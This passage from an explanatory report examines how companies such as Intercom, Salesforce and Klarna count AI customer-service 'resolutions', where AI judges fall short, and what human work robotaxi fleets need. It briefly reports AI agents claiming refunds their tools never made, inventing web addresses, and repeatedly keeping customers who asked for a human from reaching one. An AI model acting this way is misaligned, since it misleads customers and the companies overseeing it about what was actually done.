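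On May 21, 2025, Intercom announced at a public event that a reply from an employee would cancel the charge, but it withdrew the statement within two weeks. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), an Intercom employee calls the announcement a "misstep" and confirms that the company charges whenever the customer gets an answer and does not ask for further help.

In the same thread, bosbeest reported that Fin took part in 40 of the company's conversations over four weeks, and Intercom marked 16 as resolved by Fin. When bosbeest read them, he or she found that Fin had not solved 9 of the 16. That would reduce the resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%, although bosbeest gives the lower figure as 12.5%. The count comes from one dissatisfied customer with only 40 conversations, and the company's technical problems are unusually hard for an AI agent, so it can't reliably show how often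 this happens elsewhere. It does confirm that the error occurs under the rule as written, and Intercom did not dispute that.

The rule still works much the same way. According to Sher, Intercom counts a resolution if an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer has not asked for more help, but not if Fin said it had no answer before the employee replied. Another exception favors Intercom. Some companies set Fin to collect information before a hand-off. If a customer asks for a human, is asked for details and then stops replying, Intercom still counts a resolution. Fin's pricing page for companies that use it with other helpdesk software lists no such exception.

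Silent corrections distort a count of human work more than ordinary hand-offs do. Handing an unsuccessful conversation to an employee at least lowers the resolution rate, but when an employee steps in early, the company pays for the employee's time and the conversation still counts as resolved by Fin.

### What an AI judge can miss

Atlassian, like Zendesk, uses a language model to help decide whether a conversation succeeded. *About customer service agent resolutions* requires a complete answer, no hand-off, no new task for the staff and a favorable verdict from an AI judge. This improves on a rule based on silence because, if a customer asks about a double charge and receives a paragraph about delivery times, the judge can detect that the answer was useless even though she never complained.

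A judge that reads only the conversation cannot check whether the AI agent did what it said it did. The agent may write "I have refunded the second payment" even if the payment system rejected the refund. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) gives its judge evidence of which tools the agent used, when it is available, and instructs the judge to flag any action the agent claimed without a successful tool call to support it. Zendesk says its model evaluates "the text of the conversation", so it is unclear whether the model can also check the agent's claims against its tool calls.

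Tool records solve only part of the problem, because the same instructions limit the judge to assessing the AI agent on information the agent could see. That is fair to the agent, but if the account data were out of date, the agent could follow the policy perfectly, pass the assessment and leave the customer without her money.

#### Good conduct and solved problems

Some judges measure something other than resolution. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), the judge labels each conversation a success, a failure, a partial success, an appropriate transfer or a correct decision that the request was out of scope. A conversation passes if the AI agent followed its workflow closely, invented no actions, and either succeeded, transferred the customer appropriately or correctly treated the request as out of scope. This is a sensible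 test of the agent's conduct, but a company that reported the pass rate as its resolution rate would be counting cases that employees had to finish.

Judges can also be inconsistent about required hand-offs. *MM-tau-p²* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work by voice and text, includes customers with locked SIM cards, whom the agent has to transfer to an employee. The paper reports that the judge sometimes called these cases resolved and sometimes did not. More specific instructions settled two of the disputed cases, but three still produced split verdicts. The disagreement is understandable, because the agent did the right thing but the customer's SIM card was still locked.

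#### Generous scores

AI judges may also be too generous. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human raters with two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, on 242 conversations about retail orders and telecom faults. One measure was whether the AI agent achieved the customer's goal despite mishearing something. The models' scores on this measure were roughly four to nine times as high as the human scores for telecom, and 1.5 to 2.6 times as high for retail. Their ratings of the customer's experience were also about twice as high.

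The human raters disagreed with each other more about goal achievement than about any other measure, so the gap is not entirely due to the models. But all three raters gave low scores in the telecom conversations, so the difference there is hard to attribute to one strict rater. Both models are older than the ones companies will probably use at the end of 2026, and a newer judge may do better. The models agreed well with people on simpler matters, such as whether a conversation took more turns than necessary.

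Customers' reactions are not a reliable check, because a customer may not recognize a mistake. A customer who gets a wrong answer that sounds right may say "thank you" and not write back for 72 hours, and the conversation can then be judged resolved. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts reviewed 747 support conversations and found at least one error in 9.3% of those with a newly trained AI agent, compared with 25.9% in the control group. Many of these errors were minor, such as irrelevant questions, and a separate review found critical errors in only 0.7% of the segments it covered.

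#### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Simple agreement with people can be a misleading measure of an AI judge's accuracy. In the example, 650 conversations ended in confirmation or silence, and the AI agent had solved 500 of them. A useless judge that approved every conversation would agree with a perfectly accurate human reviewer 77% of the time.

Gupta and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this:

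kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the judge that approves everything, the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 77%, so kappa is zero. The Nubank team counts a kappa above 0.8 as high agreement, and its human raters must agree well enough with one another before it trusts an automated score. The team also lists known biases of AI judges, including a preference for long answers and for answers written by the same model. The preference for the same model's answers would matter to a company that used one model both to talk to customers and to grade the conversations.

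A company that publishes an AI-verified resolution rate could also publish the judge's kappa. None of the billing rules from Zendesk, Intercom, Salesforce or Atlassian includes it.

Salesforce's fixed rule is cruder than an AI judge but easier to audit. If a customer disputes a bill, Raje says, Salesforce can supply the transcripts, and the customer can check whether the required turns and feedback are there. To dispute an AI judge's verdict, someone has to read the conversation and decide whether the problem was solved. Reviewers in Singh and colleagues' study took about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, partly because they also traced speech recognition errors. At half an hour each, 100 conversations would take a person 50 hours to check.

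## How much customer service still reaches human staff?

At companies that publish figures, between a tenth and a third of customer conversations still go to employees. Their share of the work is probably larger, because they get the questions software could not answer. The published shares depend heavily on which conversations a company counts.

### Salesforce's help site

Salesforce's own help site is the best case to study because the company has repeatedly published figures on the AI agent it launched there in October 2024.

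| Date | Conversations | Resolved | Handed to an employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weeks, late 2024 | Not given | Not given | 26% |
| Early 2025 | 380,000 in total | 84% | 2% |
| Spring 2025 | 500,000 in total | Over 84% | 4% |
| July 2025 | 1 million in total | 84% to 85% | 4% to 5% |
| One week in September 2025 | 61,000 that week | 64% | 28% |
| January 2026 | 2.6 million in total | 63% | Not given |
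| June 2026 | 4.3 million in total | 70% | Not given |
| November 2026 | Over 5 million in total | "More than 63%" | Not given |

Bernard Slowey, the Salesforce executive in charge of the site's AI agent, gave the 26% figure in a July 2025 interview, *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*. The early 2025 figures come from CX Today's *Salesforce Champions Unheralded Product Growth, Closes 5,000 Agentforce Deals*, and most of the others come from Salesforce's own pages.

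Figures for how often Salesforce's automated customer service handed conversations to employees differed in 2025. In March, co-founder Parker Harris said that it resolved 85% of queries, and *Salesforce Resolves 85% of Its Customer Queries with Agentforce* (March, 2025) reported that the remaining 15% went to employees. A few weeks later, Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* put hand-offs at 4%. At 30,000 conversations a week, 15% would be 4,500 hand-offs and 4% would be 1,200.

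#### How 5% and 63% fit together

The 5% hand-off rate and the 63% resolution rate come from different periods, so the remaining 32% is not a reliable estimate of the share of conversations that were neither resolved nor handed over. Salesforce's *How Do You Know if Your AI Agent Is Doing a Good Job?* gives both rates for a single week in September 2025, when employees received about 28% of conversations and 8% were neither resolved nor handed over.

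Hand-offs had therefore risen more than fivefold since July, and the weekly numbers below may show why. The July column applies that month's rates to the 45,000 weekly conversations Salesforce reported at the time.

| | Typical week, July 2025 | One week, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 45,000 | 61,000 |
| Resolved | 37,800 | 39,000 |
| Handed to an employee | 2,250 | 17,000 |
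| Neither | 4,950 | 5,000 |

The AI agent resolved about as many conversations as before, and almost all the growth was in hand-offs. This could be because Salesforce had started sending customers to the AI agent who previously opened support cases another way. Salesforce has since added a separate measure for customers who ask for a human immediately, which it says shows how many use the AI agent as "the front door to create a case." It does not say whether or when it changed the route to its support staff, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, the fall from 84% to 64% reflects a change in who was using the AI agent, not a decline in its answers.

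The 8% are probably mostly people who opened the chat and left, since Salesforce counts people who leave before asking a question as "abandons". It defines a resolution on this site as an interaction that ends without a hand-off to human staff, so the 64% is close to a containment rate (the share of interactions that never reach a person) and includes customers who gave up after a useless answer. Salesforce also tracks how many customers confirm that their problem is solved. That would be a better measure, but the headline rates are not limited to those customers.

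#### Did the rate recover in 2026?

Salesforce (2026) first reported the 2.6 million conversations and the 63% on January 15. An April 29 article from Salesforce (2026) repeated both numbers but dated them to "a few months" after early 2025. That can't be right, because the total was still about 1.5 million in September 2025.

The resolution rates Salesforce announced in January and June measure different things, so the rise from 63% to 70% doesn't necessarily mean its AI agent improved. In January, Salesforce wrote that the agent "now resolves" 63% of questions, which describes the rate at the time. In June, it wrote that the agent had resolved 70% of all 4.3 million inquiries since launch. If the agent resolved 84% of the first million, it needed to resolve only 66% of the other 3.3 million to average 70%. *Why Salesforce Agentforce Contact Center Just Changed the Automation Scorecard*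 (Carter, 2026) also points out that the 70% has no stated period or independent audit.

By late November 2026, Salesforce's page on the help site listed over five million conversations, with "more than 63%" resolved. If the average had really fallen from 70% to 63% over the last 700,000 conversations, the AI agent would have resolved only a fifth of them. Salesforce more likely updated the total and left the old percentage in place.

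#### How good the answers are

Salesforce separately tests whether its AI agent gives good answers. According to Stauber, who leads the team responsible, the team writes realistic customer questions based on support data, and experts decide what a good answer to each must contain. Software then puts the questions to the live AI agent, and a language model checks whether the agent's first answer is relevant, correct and complete. In October 2025, 60% of answers passed, and 76% passed in a later test.

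In one earlier test the agent scored 59%, partly because it invented web addresses. Stauber notes that a failed answer may be correct but incomplete, and a real customer can ask a follow-up question. The score therefore does not equal the share of customers who got help, but it suggests that not every customer whose case was counted as resolved received a full answer.

### Why Salesforce stopped trying to minimize hand-offs

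Salesforce originally aimed for a hand-off rate of 1%. Slowey told VentureBeat that his team celebrated reaching it, until they read the conversations. Customers were asking for a human, and the AI agent "kept trying" to help them instead. Salesforce made it easier to reach an employee, and the rate rose to about 5%.

This seems to contradict Slowey's other account, in which the rate fell from 26% to 5%. Both can be true if the rate dropped to 1% or 2% over the first months and then rose. The 5% was therefore a deliberate choice, not the lowest rate the software could achieve.

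Jim Roth, president of Salesforce Customer Success, gave the same reason in a blog post quoted in *Agentic AI doesn’t spell the end of human call centre workers* (Tredger, 2025). "People still want humans," he wrote, adding that the company had made it too difficult to reach one. Salesforce also instructed the AI agent to send every question about contract renewals to an employee, even if the agent could answer it. One obvious reason is that renewals bring in revenue, although Salesforce says only that such conversations suit humans better.

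A company can easily achieve a low hand-off rate by making human staff hard to reach, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that software is handling customers' requests.

### From 9,000 support staff to 5,000

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said on a 2025 podcast that the company had cut its support workforce from about 9,000 people to about 5,000, HR Dive reported. That is a 44% cut, while support cases had fallen only 5% by July 2025. If both figures are right and nothing else changed, each remaining employee would have to handle about 70% more cases.

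The gap may exist because AI tools help employees finish cases faster, or because Benioff's count includes people who moved to other departments but still do related work. March (2025), in *Salesforce Undergoes Mass Reskilling, Fills Over Half of New Roles*, wrote that Salesforce had hinted at plans to redeploy 4,500 support agents. The confirmed number was about 500 customer service workers by May 2025, according to Shein (2025), in *Salesforce 'Reduced Some Hiring Needs' With AI*. Salesforce says it also left some jobs unfilled when people departed, but it does not say how many of the 4,000 positions disappeared in each way. Some former support engineers now evaluate the AI agent's answers, so part of the human labor remains in a different role.

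The 5% drop also shows that few "resolved" conversations replace a support case. At 45,000 conversations a week and an 84% resolution rate, the AI agent would resolve almost two million a year. Salesforce's staff receive about two million support requests a year, so a 5% drop is roughly 100,000 cases, or one for every 20 resolutions. Because Salesforce was growing, the number of cases might have risen without the AI agent. If it had risen by 10%, in line with the company's revenue, the true reduction would be about 14%. However, Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary whose software monitors the AI agent, also says the agent deflects about 5% of *potential* support cases, which suggests that the 5% figure may already allow for growth.

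The other 19 customers in every 20 may still have received real help, which saved their own time instead of an employee's.

Salesforce's two-to-one ratio of AI to human volume implies that employees handle a third of inquiries. Their share may also be higher, because a conversation that starts with the AI agent and ends with an employee may be counted in both totals. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) gives the AI agent's total as four million by May 2026, which implies about two million for employees. If 28% of the AI agent's conversations went on to an employee, there were about 4.9 million separate inquiries, and employees handled 41% of them.

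### Klarna and the work of 853 people

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, made the best-known claim that AI had replaced customer service staff. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. Klarna's spokesperson has put the assistant's share at two-thirds of inquiries, while Mousicos (2025), in *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul*, gives 75% of chats. Depending on which share is right, employees handled either 1.15 million or about 770,000 conversations in the same month.

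The 700 figure is an estimate of work, not a count of people who lost their jobs. Salesforce's January article says Klarna replaced 700 employees with AI in 2023, and Mousicos writes that the company laid off about 700 people in 2022. Any layoffs in those years came before the assistant's first month, so the estimate cannot be based on them.

#### How to calculate a staff equivalent

The simplest method is:

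staff equivalent = (conversations × minutes an employee would need for each) ÷ minutes one employee works

Klarna's estimate that 2.3 million conversations equal the work of 700 employees does not appear exaggerated. An employee who works 21 eight-hour days a month works 168 hours, so 700 employees could handle that many conversations in a month only if each took about three minutes. At five minutes each, the work would require about 1,140 employees, and at ten minutes, about 2,280. Klarna may have assumed that employees handle several chats at once, or left out conversations that the assistant did not finish.

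The assumption that an employee would otherwise have handled every conversation is weaker, because instant answers attract extra questions. Zendesk's chief executive, Tom Eggemeier, told Tutova that he had contacted companies' customer service about ten times in a week, more than in the whole previous year. If customers started a third of Klarna's chats only because the assistant answers at once, the figure of 700 would fall to about 470.

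The method also assumes that the assistant solved customers' problems and that customers did not come back with them. Klarna reported that repeat issues fell by 25% after the launch, which supports this assumption.

#### The return of human agents

Klarna began recruiting human agents again in May 2025. It sought remote workers, including students, people in rural areas and loyal Klarna users, for what chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type" workforce. He said customers must always be able to reach a human. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told CX Dive that customers had complained of generic answers and that Klarna had laid off people with valuable knowledge. Klarna said customer satisfaction had not fallen, and described the hiring as a pilot that combined AI with human support, "not a step back from automation."

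Klarna's third-quarter 2025 results fit that description. Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time employees, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million. He did not present the human hires as replacing the assistant. But over the same year, the quarterly cost of customer service and operations rose from $42 million to $50 million.

Klarna could save money with the assistant even as its costs rose, because its active customers increased by 32% to 114 million. Cost per customer for the quarter fell 10%, from about 49 cents to 44 cents. The $60 million saving is Klarna's estimate of how much more it would have spent without the assistant, so it doesn't appear as a reduction in the accounts. The cost category also includes operations other than customer service, so readers can't use it to work out how many people answer customers.

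### Why other companies report higher rates

Carter reports an average resolution rate of 76% for Fin, which has more than 30,000 customers, and Eggemeier reports 80% to 90% for Zendesk's most advanced customers. These rates are higher than Salesforce's 63% to 70%, but this does not show that Fin's or Zendesk's software is better, because each rate covers a different selection of conversations.

Zendesk's figure covers only its most successful customers, and survey data give some idea of how unusual they are. According to CXM's *40% of AI Service Interactions Now Complete Without a Human*, which discusses a Salesforce report, employees are still involved in 60% of AI service interactions. Salesforce's business customers also seem to have had many more hand-offs than its own help site. Focus on Force's *The Agentforce experiment* reports that the rate of hand-offs from AI agents to employees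 rose from 22% in the first quarter of 2025 to 32% in the second, when Salesforce was reporting 4% or 5% for its help site. That article is a second-hand source, and the rise could mean either that the AI agents failed more or that companies made humans easier to reach.

An average of companies' resolution rates can also differ from the share of all conversations that AI resolves. Suppose AI resolves 90% of a small shop's 1,000 conversations and 50% of a bank's 9,000. The average of the two rates is 70%, but AI resolves only 54% of all the conversations. If Fin's 76% is such an average, a few large companies with hard questions would barely affect it.

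A resolution rate may also cover only some of the channels customers use. If an AI agent answers only chats, and chats are half of a company's contacts, a 76% resolution rate means that AI resolves 38% of all contacts. The tablet maker reMarkable reports its result as a share of all contacts. Its AI agent took over 35% of them, or 7,350 queries a month, which leaves about 13,650 for people.

Some reported percentages do not measure resolution at all. Carter compares four Salesforce customers:

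- At Telepass, AI resolved 87% of inquiries without an employee, out of 40,000 conversations a week. That leaves about 5,200 a week for people.
- At Florida Prepaid, an AI agent greets 75% of callers during business hours, using only public information. Greeting a caller is not the same as solving the problem.
- Vivino, a wine marketplace, resolves issues 70% faster and has 37 support staff for 74 million users.
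- At PenFed, a credit union, the software listens to calls and helps the employees who answer them, so the employees still handle every one of those calls.

Much of the remaining difference comes from the types of questions customers ask. An AI agent at a toll payment company such as Telepass probably gets many similar questions, whereas Salesforce's customers ask about software they have often modified themselves. Resolution rates can also fall as a service expands beyond its first users. Salesforce reported an 87% resolution rate for the Japanese version of its agent three weeks after launch. The rate was 77% after 50,000 conversations, according to Salesforce's *2 Million Conversations Handled by Agentforce, and We’re Just Getting Started*.

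### What surveys of customers and employers add

Consumers rate AI less favorably in surveys than in the companies' own satisfaction scores. In a study by the telecommunications company Verizon, cited by HR Dive, 88% of consumers were satisfied with digital customer service led by humans, compared with 60% for interactions with AI alone. In a survey by HubSpot and SurveyMonkey, more than four in five people said they would prefer a human if the waiting time were the same. A Zendesk survey found that 84% of consumers want a human option.

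Salesforce and Klarna both say that customers rate their AI about as highly as their employees. Tredger gives Salesforce's score as 4.2, presumably out of five. But if a company gives AI its easiest questions, the AI should score higher, so equal scores could mean that it does worse than employees on comparable questions. It is also unclear what customers are rating. A reviewer for the independent site Salesforce Ben tried Salesforce's help site and could not tell whether its five-point scale rated the answers or the whole interaction.

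The consumer surveys also have weaknesses. People who say they prefer humans are partly judging the older chatbots they remember, and customers can be satisfied without having their problem solved. A stronger test, which none of the surveys above used, would randomly assign similar customers to an AI agent or an employee and ask both groups a week later whether their problem was solved.

In 2025, the research firm Gartner predicted that half of the organizations planning to cut customer service staff because of AI would abandon those plans. Klarna's hiring fits that forecast, but Salesforce's smaller support team does not. The 50% figure is a prediction about companies' plans, not a count of companies that have rehired people.

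### Are the remaining cases harder?

The conversations that reach employees probably take longer than average. Leggett says AI fully automates simple inquiries, while the "more nuanced questions" go to people. Gautam Vasudev, a Salesforce executive interviewed in Wilkinson's *Inside Agentforce Contact Center*, recommends AI for repetitive, low-risk requests such as checking an order. He says customers still want a person for complicated or high-stakes problems, especially in healthcare and finance. If the AI agent tries to solve one of these problems and fails, the company pays for both the software and the employee.

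The next table shows how this could affect the amount of work left for employees, as a share of what they would have done without AI. The hand-off shares are close to those at Zendesk's most advanced customers, on Salesforce's help site in September 2025 and at Klarna, but the time ratios are assumptions.

| Share of conversations that reach employees | Same length as the others | Twice as long | Four times as long |
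|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 26% | 41% |
| 28% | 28% | 44% | 61% |
| 33% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

If the conversations left for employees are four times as long as the automated ones, a company that automates 85% of its conversations has removed only 59% of the work.

Salesforce's numbers suggest that the real ratio can be much higher. If its 5,000 support staff each work 1,800 hours a year and together receive two million requests in that time, the company pays for 4.5 hours of support time per request. At the September 2025 rate, the AI agent resolves about two million conversations a year. If each would have taken an employee 15 minutes, the AI agent does about 5% of the total work, although it resolves about half of the cases. If each would have taken an hour, its share would still be only 18%. The 4.5-hour estimate is too high because some of the 5,000 are managers or work on other things.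 The figure of two million requests may also be out of date, since it has been on Salesforce's page since at least May 2025. But correcting for these problems would have to change the estimate greatly to bring the employees' share of the time down to their share of the cases.

Figures on the software's activity at DirecTV, a television company, show the same gap. According to Benioff, the company's AI agents perform 50,000 actions a week and saved billing representatives nearly 300 hours in under a year, which is less than two months of work for one person. The actions may also have saved time elsewhere in the company, but their number is a poor measure of how much labor the software replaced.

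Other effects shorten the cases that employees handle. PenFed's employee-assistance software cut the time staff spent handling calls by 10% and the paperwork afterwards by half. An AI agent that has already collected the order number and tried the obvious fixes can also save an employee several minutes. Some hand-offs are also easy. Many of the 17,000 hand-offs in Salesforce's September week may have come from people with ordinary questions who wanted a human from the start.

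Over the longer term, the loss of easy questions may slow employees down. CXM notes that new staff used to learn a company's products by repeatedly answering routine questions. If AI answers those, trainees start with the hard cases and may take longer on each one than somebody with a year of practice would have.

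## What other human work do these services need, and what does it cost?

Counts of remote assistants and hand-offs don't include the people who clean the cars, test them in new cities, write the help articles and check the AI agent's answers. For robotaxis, this work probably costs several times as much per ride as remote assistance. In customer service, much of it is a fixed cost, so it adds more per conversation at companies that handle fewer conversations.

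### Who does a taxi driver's other tasks?

*Shifting, Not Shrinking* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2023) lists the tasks behind a taxi ride and identifies who does each one at a robotaxi company. The George Washington University researchers took 11 robotaxi rides, interviewed 13 experts who knew the operations of six companies, and drew on two earlier studies of taxi and ride-hailing drivers.

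| Task | Ordinary taxi | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Driver | Automated driving system |
| Cleaning and refueling or charging | Driver | Service technician |
| Answering passengers' questions | Driver | Remote employee and app |
| Helping passengers inside the car | Driver | Nobody |
| Dealing with breakdowns and crashes | Driver | Field support agent |
| Collecting the fare | Driver | App |
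| Watching or advising the car remotely | Not needed | Remote employee |
| Repairs | Mechanic | Mechanic, who also services the sensors |

Many of the field support agents used to be safety drivers. Where the table lists "nobody", robotaxis save some labor because the work is no longer done. One interviewee said that very little technology replaces "the people helping people part" of the job. If a passenger needs an arm to lean on while getting in, a robotaxi company has to send someone, build a car that can help, or leave that passenger to other services.

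The team later added government data on occupations. In *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions*, Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2026) argue that it is a mistake to study only the automated task, because companies regroup the remaining tasks into new jobs. The 2023 table appears to contain examples of the three patterns they name: the driver's tasks are spread over several people (distributing), one remote employee both answers passengers and advises the car (consolidating), and some of the remote work exists only to support the automation (scaffolding). Companies can group tasks differently. Waymo, for instance, keeps rider support separate from remote assistance.

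The 2023 list covers only work directly involved in providing rides, so it excludes the people who program the app or train the driving software. Most of the people interviewed for it were experts on regulation and operations, who may know less about night work at depots.

### A shift in a San Francisco depot

In *Cleaning Up Poop*, Reist (2026) interviewed an anonymous contractor who looked after Waymo's cars at several San Francisco depots. Transdev, a transport company that Waymo hires, employed the worker. The job paid $29 an hour and came with a week of training, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. Workers moved between depots and learned where they would work only two hours before a shift.

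*Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (Guillaud, 2026) describes the work handlers do while a car charges. They clean its sensors, check it for faults, copy its recorded data onto external storage and make sure that any software update has downloaded. They then put the car back into autonomous mode so that it can leave to find customers. Handlers pass the worst messes to a specialist cleaner, who once had to remove two pig heads from a back seat. Many technical repairs consist of switching the car off and turning it on again half an hour later, and handlers clear a fault called "move vehicle" by moving the car a few centimeters.

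Cars entering and leaving the depot also block each other. The worker described 50 cars stuck at once while passersby shouted at the staff. Transdev and Waymo discourage handlers from stepping in because, they say, the cars will otherwise never learn to clear such jams. To move a car by hand, a handler must climb in, disengage the system and record a reason. If the Wi-Fi is poor, the handler must also physically connect a phone to the car. One expert in the 2023 study hoped that cars would eventually drive themselves to the charger and through the car wash, which would reduce depot labor. In San Francisco, cars already drive themselves in and out of the depot, which creates some new work.

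The interview appeared in a left-wing magazine openly hostile to Waymo, so the complaints may not be typical, though the tasks probably are. *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) describes workers at a Nashville depot. Lyft arranged their interviews, which would tend to bias them toward favorable accounts of the work. One of the workers, Chauncy Thompson, inspects, charges and cleans the cars and checks their tires. He prefers this to driving for Lyft, partly because the hours are regular.

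The San Francisco worker also believed that a remote operator in the Philippines could take control of a stuck car, but Waymo told Senator Markey that nobody can drive its cars remotely. A handler who sees a car start moving after a remote employee connects to it cannot easily tell whether the employee is advising the car or controlling it.

### How many people work outside the car?

In its letter to the senator, in Interiano's file, Waymo contrasts its 70 remote assistants on duty with a much larger local workforce, including test drivers, mechanics, electricians, builders, service staff, security guards, facilities managers and supervisors. The letter's introduction puts the total at "thousands of jobs", and the letter later mentions "hundreds of job opportunities" in the cities Waymo serves. Waymo's *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing*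 (2026) also gives "thousands of roles", including those at partner companies such as Transdev and Avis Budget Group. None of these figures is a headcount, and they combine ongoing fleet jobs with temporary construction jobs.

In Nashville, Waymo owns the cars and handles the driving technology, while Lyft's subsidiary Flexdrive cleans, charges, inspects and repairs them, according to The Next Web's *Waymo robotaxis go live on the Lyft app in Nashville*. In April, Flexdrive's chief executive announced more than 70 full-time jobs and a depot able to charge "hundreds" of cars (Parks (2026), in *Flexdrive by Lyft’s Next Era of AV Fleet Management Starts in Nashville*). If "hundreds" means 300, that is about one employee for every four cars.

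At that ratio, the 3,000 cars Waymo had in February would need about 700 depot workers, more than twice the roughly 290 remote assistants Waymo has to employ to keep 70 on duty. Jalopnik reports that each of Waymo's depots has about 70 workers, but it may have applied the Nashville figure to all of them.

Test drivers are harder to count because their numbers rise and fall as Waymo prepares new cities. The trade newsletter AV Fleet Tech reported that Waymo was mapping Chicago's streets with safety drivers at the wheel. An article from Bangor University discusses whether the safety drivers in London's planned robotaxi trials have a new skilled occupation or a temporary job that will end once the cars can drive without them. It can be both at an expanding company, because the job ends in one city and starts in the next, and the company keeps paying test drivers until it stops expanding.

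### What the human work costs per ride

The cost of human work in an average ride is the sum of the costs of all the roles:

human cost per ride = sum over roles of (hourly wage × human minutes per ride ÷ 60)

The remote assistance minutes below come from Waymo's February figures. The depot minutes assume that 70 people work 40 hours a week on 300 cars, and that each car provides 133 rides a week, the average for Waymo's fleet in February. That gives 168,000 minutes of work for about 40,000 rides. The $29 wage is the San Francisco handler's. The other wages and minutes are assumptions, including one hour-long roadside retrieval for every 500 rides.

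| Role | Minutes per ride | Hourly wage | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | 1.8 | $20 | $0.60 |
| Depot work, including maintenance | 4.2 | $29 | $2.03 |
| Rider support | 0.3 | $20 | $0.10 |
| Roadside retrieval | 0.12 | $29 | $0.06 |
| Total | 6.4 | | $2.79 |

Depot work makes up almost three-quarters of the estimated wage cost per ride, and remote assistance about a fifth. Remote assistants, half of whom work in the Philippines, would have to earn about $68 an hour, far more than the estimate assumes, to cost as much per ride as depot staff. All these costs are too low because they leave out payroll taxes, insurance, managers and the contractor's profit.

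The result is much more sensitive to the number of cars that share the depot staff:

| Cars served by 70 employees | Depot minutes per ride | Depot cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6 | $6.09 |
| 200 | 6.3 | $3.05 |
| 300 | 4.2 | $2.03 |
| 500 | 2.5 | $1.22 |

A new depot may rank near the top of this table in its first months, because the company has to hire and train people before all the cars arrive.

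Remote work becomes the largest labor cost when people have to watch the cars. A Waymo ride takes about 40 minutes of driving at 15 mph, including the empty miles. If one person watched three cars, as Chinese regulators once required, each ride would take 13.3 minutes of that person's time, which costs $4.44 at $20 an hour. With one person per car, the labor would cost $13.33 per ride, about the same as paying a driver that wage.

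Small physical jobs can also be expensive. *Some Waymo riders are so lazy that gig workers are getting paid* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Waymo has paid gig workers up to $24 to close a door that a passenger left open. At $24, closing a door costs as much as the depot work on about 12 rides. If one ride in 200 needed this, it would add 12 cents to the cost of the average ride, twice as much as roadside retrieval in the example.

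The cost of test driving per ride depends on the period over which the company spreads it. If 50 drivers prepare a city for six months at $29 an hour, they cost about $1.5 million. At 40,000 rides a week, this adds 73 cents per ride if spread over one year, but only 15 cents if spread over five. A company could therefore make a new city look much more or less labor-intensive by choosing a different period.

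### Fewer jobs and busier cars

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) gives the most detailed academic estimate of these costs. It models an ordinary taxi service and a robotaxi service separately, adding up the costs of vehicles, operations and each frontline job. The robotaxi model is based on observed rides, 27 interviews and company documents. For the taxi model, Nurullaeva collected data on existing taxi companies, according to George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024).

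In the models, robotaxis cost less to operate than ordinary taxis, though labor remained a significant expense. If robotaxis replaced taxis, the number of frontline jobs would fall by 57% to 76%, and the distribution of wages would shift upward.

The worked example gives a similar result. Its 6.4 minutes of human work per ride replace 40 minutes of driving at an average of 15 mph, a reduction of 84%. At 25 mph, the drive would take 24 minutes and the reduction would be 73%. The comparison is rough because the example counts hours instead of jobs and ignores the time taxi drivers spend cleaning and refueling.

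In the 2024 study, robotaxi costs were very sensitive to the number of vehicles each worker supported when that number was small, but companies reached economies of scale fairly quickly. The savings in the depot table also shrink as the fleet grows. Going from 100 cars to 200 saves about $3 per ride, while going from 300 to 500 saves only 81 cents. Once a fleet is large, cutting more staff saves little and may make passengers wait longer for help. Kaplan and colleagues advise companies to weigh the savings against the waits.

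Whether robotaxis could compete depended most on how intensively the company used its cars, measured by utilization and annual mileage. The Eno Center for Transportation, a think tank, points to the high fixed cost of the cars and their digital infrastructure. An idle car still costs money, and so do the people who inspected it that morning. Lyft executive Jeremy Bird told Axios (*Why Lyft could be Waymo's ideal ride-hailing partner*, 2026) that Lyft will hold itself "most accountable to" high utilization in Nashville, whichever app a passenger uses.

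Robotaxis now spend an average of 18 minutes empty between passengers, down from 28 in 2023, according to a study by Awad Abdelhalim described by Streetsblog SF (2026). At 15 mph, the passenger part of an average Waymo ride in California takes about 17 minutes. If that has not changed, a car now starts a new ride every 35 minutes instead of every 45, and human work that depends on the number of cars costs 22% less per ride. The cost of cleaning per ride does not fall in the same way, because more passengers leave more litter. Abdelhalim also notes that a larger fleet means more cars driving empty, which cancels some of the gain.

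Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, says the company has not eliminated jobs in the cities where it has operated for a few years (Burleigh, 2026, *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*). This does not contradict the 57% to 76% range, which applies if robotaxis replace taxis. So far, Waymo may have taken only a small share of rides or attracted new ones.

Burleigh also cites an estimate from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, that companies will need 190 workers, including factory workers, for every 1,000 driverless vehicles deployed each year. The group expects 9 million vehicles over 15 years, or 600,000 a year, and 114,000 jobs. Once all 9 million were on the road, there would be about 13 of these jobs per 1,000 vehicles.

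### The work around a customer service conversation

An AI customer service agent needs no depot, but it does need people to keep its information and instructions up to date.

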